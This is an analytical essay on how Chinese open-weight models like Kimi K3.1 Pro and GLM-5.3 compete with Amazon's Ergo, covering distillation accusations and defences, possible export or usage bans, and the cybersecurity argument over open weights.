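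Chinese laboratories can save some of their scarce computing power through distillation. A developer sends a closed model many thousands of tasks, records how it solves them and trains its own, weaker model to do the same. The closed model can also help with reinforcement learning by writing practice tasks or grading the weaker model's attempts.

On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models.

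Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The technique is standard, and many developers distill their own large models into smaller ones, but the American complaint is about companies distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation had helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official said Washington considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three had an interest in the answer they gave, and none could test it by training Kimi again without the outputs of American models.

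The timing of Kimi K3.1 Pro favors the second view. It matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 52 days before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's extra post-training took about three months, so it probably began before Fable 5.1 was available. Moonshot could have distilled earlier Claude or GPT models, but it must then have improved on them.

Lambert offers another explanation for why Chinese laboratories stay so close behind. He told Shao, in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, that they are fast followers, which know what a successful model looks like because others have already built one. When OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, for example, other laboratories knew the idea was worth the money. Followers get this benefit without copying another model's answers, and no security measure can prevent it.

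Anthropic published *Distillation defenses* on 12 October 2026, and OpenAI followed on 20 November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. A closed company can check who its customers are and block accounts that seem to be collecting training data. It can also show customers only the model's result and hide its reasoning. These measures are imperfect, because a determined developer can spread its requests over many accounts, and a company that blocks accounts too readily will lose honest customers.

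K3.1 Pro came out too soon after Anthropic's post to show whether the defenses work. The models that Chinese laboratories release in 2027 will be a better test. If distillation is the main reason for these laboratories' progress, their lag should grow noticeably unless they have found a way around the defenses. Effective defenses would also hurt American developers of open models if they use distillation.

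Laboratories can also buy training material. In the October essay, Lambert wrote that much recent progress comes from practice tasks that closely resemble the tests, and that some open-model developers may depend on suppliers who are slow to deliver them. Some of those suppliers are American. In December, Lambert and Brand discussed whether American data companies should sell to China at all, so Washington could restrict these sales next. Schneider doubts that China would be stuck without American suppliers, since it has plenty of educated people who could write the material.

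### The next Kimi and GLM models

Lambert expected big gains around the turn of the year, probably from GLM 6 or Kimi 3.5. In mid-November he still described expectations for the next GLM as high.

If either model arrives on time, the gap between the two countries will probably grow before an American company can release a competing model. Amazon has not announced a successor to Ergo, and Nemotron 4 Super comes from the middle of NVIDIA's range. A stronger Kimi or GLM would add to the 84 days that already separate Ergo from K3.1 Pro.

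Moonshot may also be preparing a smaller model. In the October podcast, Lambert noticed that it had added "Pro" to the name of K3.1, which suggested that a faster, cheaper "Flash" version was coming. Such a model could be a bigger problem for Amazon than a stronger flagship. Ergo's main advantage over K3.1 Pro is that it is smaller and easier to host, and a good Kimi model half Ergo's size would give that advantage to Moonshot.

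The strength of Chinese research teams is another reason to expect the Chinese lead to last. Lambert visited most of the leading laboratories in the spring of 2026, though not DeepSeek. He told Shao that their researchers seemed unusually willing to do the unglamorous work that improves a model, such as speeding up one small piece of software, and seemed to care more about the model than about getting their own ideas into it. Many were students or recent graduates, who had time to absorb the details of a complicated project. Lambert contrasted this with Meta's Llama 4, which people had told him was harmed by political fights between executives.

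These are impressions from a short tour, and two to four communications staff usually sat in on the meetings. Lambert himself called the contrast an oversimplification, and Shao thought it underrated younger Chinese founders, who seemed more individualistic than their predecessors. But the models support Lambert's main point. Moonshot and Zhipu have each released strong upgrades within months of the last version, which takes disciplined work regardless of culture.

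Lambert was less sure that these teams would invent the next big idea. Some Chinese industry leaders told him privately that their education system rewards memorization too much for that to happen soon, though university leaders were trying to change it. A lack of new ideas could keep Chinese laboratories behind OpenAI and Anthropic, but it matters less for their lead in open-weight models, because Amazon is also following the closed companies.

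### Who could cut off American users

American companies may lose access to Chinese models, however good the models are. Existing restrictions are mostly narrow. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices in early 2025, mainly because of worries about data going to China. A company that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own servers avoids that problem. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader law that would have banned imports of AI technology from China.

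Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out, as Andrew Polk and Kendra Schaefer discussed on the Trivium China podcast. Sanctions on Moonshot could scare off large American hosts even if the law did not clearly forbid them to run weights they had already downloaded, because few companies would want to test that in court.

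Washington can also restrict a model quickly. ChinaTalk reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter in June 2026 restricting access to Claude Fable 5, and that the model soon became unavailable. It says the letter followed a call in which Amazon's Andy Jassy warned the administration about ways around the model's safeguards. Officials would need different powers to restrict Kimi, because Fable 5 was an American model under American export law, but the episode makes a sudden cut-off easier to imagine.

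The November chip rule covers computing power for Chinese companies, not Americans' use of Chinese models, so an American host can still run Kimi for American customers. The rule also removed the export category that the Biden administration had created to control American AI model weights leaving the country.

Beijing could cut off access first. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, Chinese officials have been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed, since June. The Ministry of Commerce is leading the talks, which have included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options range from simple registration to keeping the most capable models inside China, and the government had not decided by July. Strict limits would conflict with Xi Jinping's plan, announced the same summer, to make China the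 world's leading supplier of AI. Still, a company that builds on GLM has to consider that the government might not let Zhipu publish the next version.

### The argument over cyberattacks

The cut-off that Lambert fears and opposes would probably follow a major cyberattack using a Chinese open-weight model. One security argument for it is that nobody can recall published weights. Another is that some companies already sell access to models that someone has retrained not to refuse requests. Officials also worry about depending on a rival power and about hidden flaws that a developer might have deliberately trained into a model.

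A ban on American use of Chinese models would reduce dependence on them and exposure to their hidden flaws more than it would prevent attacks, because criminals and foreign intelligence services would keep their copies. It would also deprive law-abiding American security teams of the models. Under such a ban, Hugging Face could not have used GLM after the July break-in.

Lambert changed his mind somewhat during October about how dangerous open-weight models are. Early that month he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Claude Mythos with open weights in April. He said that GLM-5.3 had since become similarly capable at cybersecurity, and that little seemed to have changed in the month after its weights came out.

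Several weeks of serious software flaws and reported break-ins followed. On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might have been the wrong word. He now expected an expensive and turbulent period in which companies would have to change how they maintain software. He still thought open-weight models helped defenders, who usually have more money and staff than attackers. Finding a flaw is also only one of several steps in causing harm, and many criminals stick to simpler methods that already work.

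Lambert guessed that people were finding most of the new flaws with closed models, but said he was very unsure. If so, banning Kimi and GLM would not address the larger source of the problem. If people are finding most of them with open models instead, the case for some restriction on open weights is stronger, though banning Americans from using the models would still be a poor way to stop foreign attackers.

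A restriction might also cover American open models. One based on a model's country of origin would exempt Ergo, but one based on what a model can do, or on whether users can remove its safeguards, would cover it, since people have already posted altered versions of Ergo. The legal status of an American company's model built on Qwen would also need settling.

Lambert's November essay warned that a hasty law would be hard to undo, would deprive researchers of models they can study, and would further concentrate power in a few closed companies. It argued that politicians would see the risks of open models more easily than the benefits, because much of the useful work happens on private servers where nobody can count it. Lambert works on open models and would be badly hurt by such a law, but work on private servers is indeed hard to measure.

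### What a ban would do for Ergo

If the US government banned only Chinese models, Ergo would become the best open-weight model that American companies could legally use. Many of them would have to switch within weeks, and Amazon would gain customers without improving the model.

Some of those customers would get worse results. At the success rates Amazon reports for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a company that switched from K3.1 Pro to Ergo would go from about 367 failures to 538 on 1,000 similar jobs. A company switching from GLM-5.3 would have fewer failures. Either company would also have to repeat any fine-tuning.

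Not all of the demand would go to Amazon. Companies with simple jobs might choose Inkling 2 Small, and others might pay for a cheap closed model instead. Hosts would also face less competition from Chinese models, so Ergo's price could rise, particularly because Amazon's license lets it decide which large companies may offer the model.

The possibility of a ban already helps Ergo a little. A bank choosing a model for the next five years may accept somewhat lower scores to avoid an expensive emergency switch. Sales of Ergo could therefore grow quickly in 2027 even if American models have not caught up. Under a ban, companies in Europe and Asia could still use Kimi unless their own governments or Beijing stopped them, while their American competitors would have to use a weaker open model.
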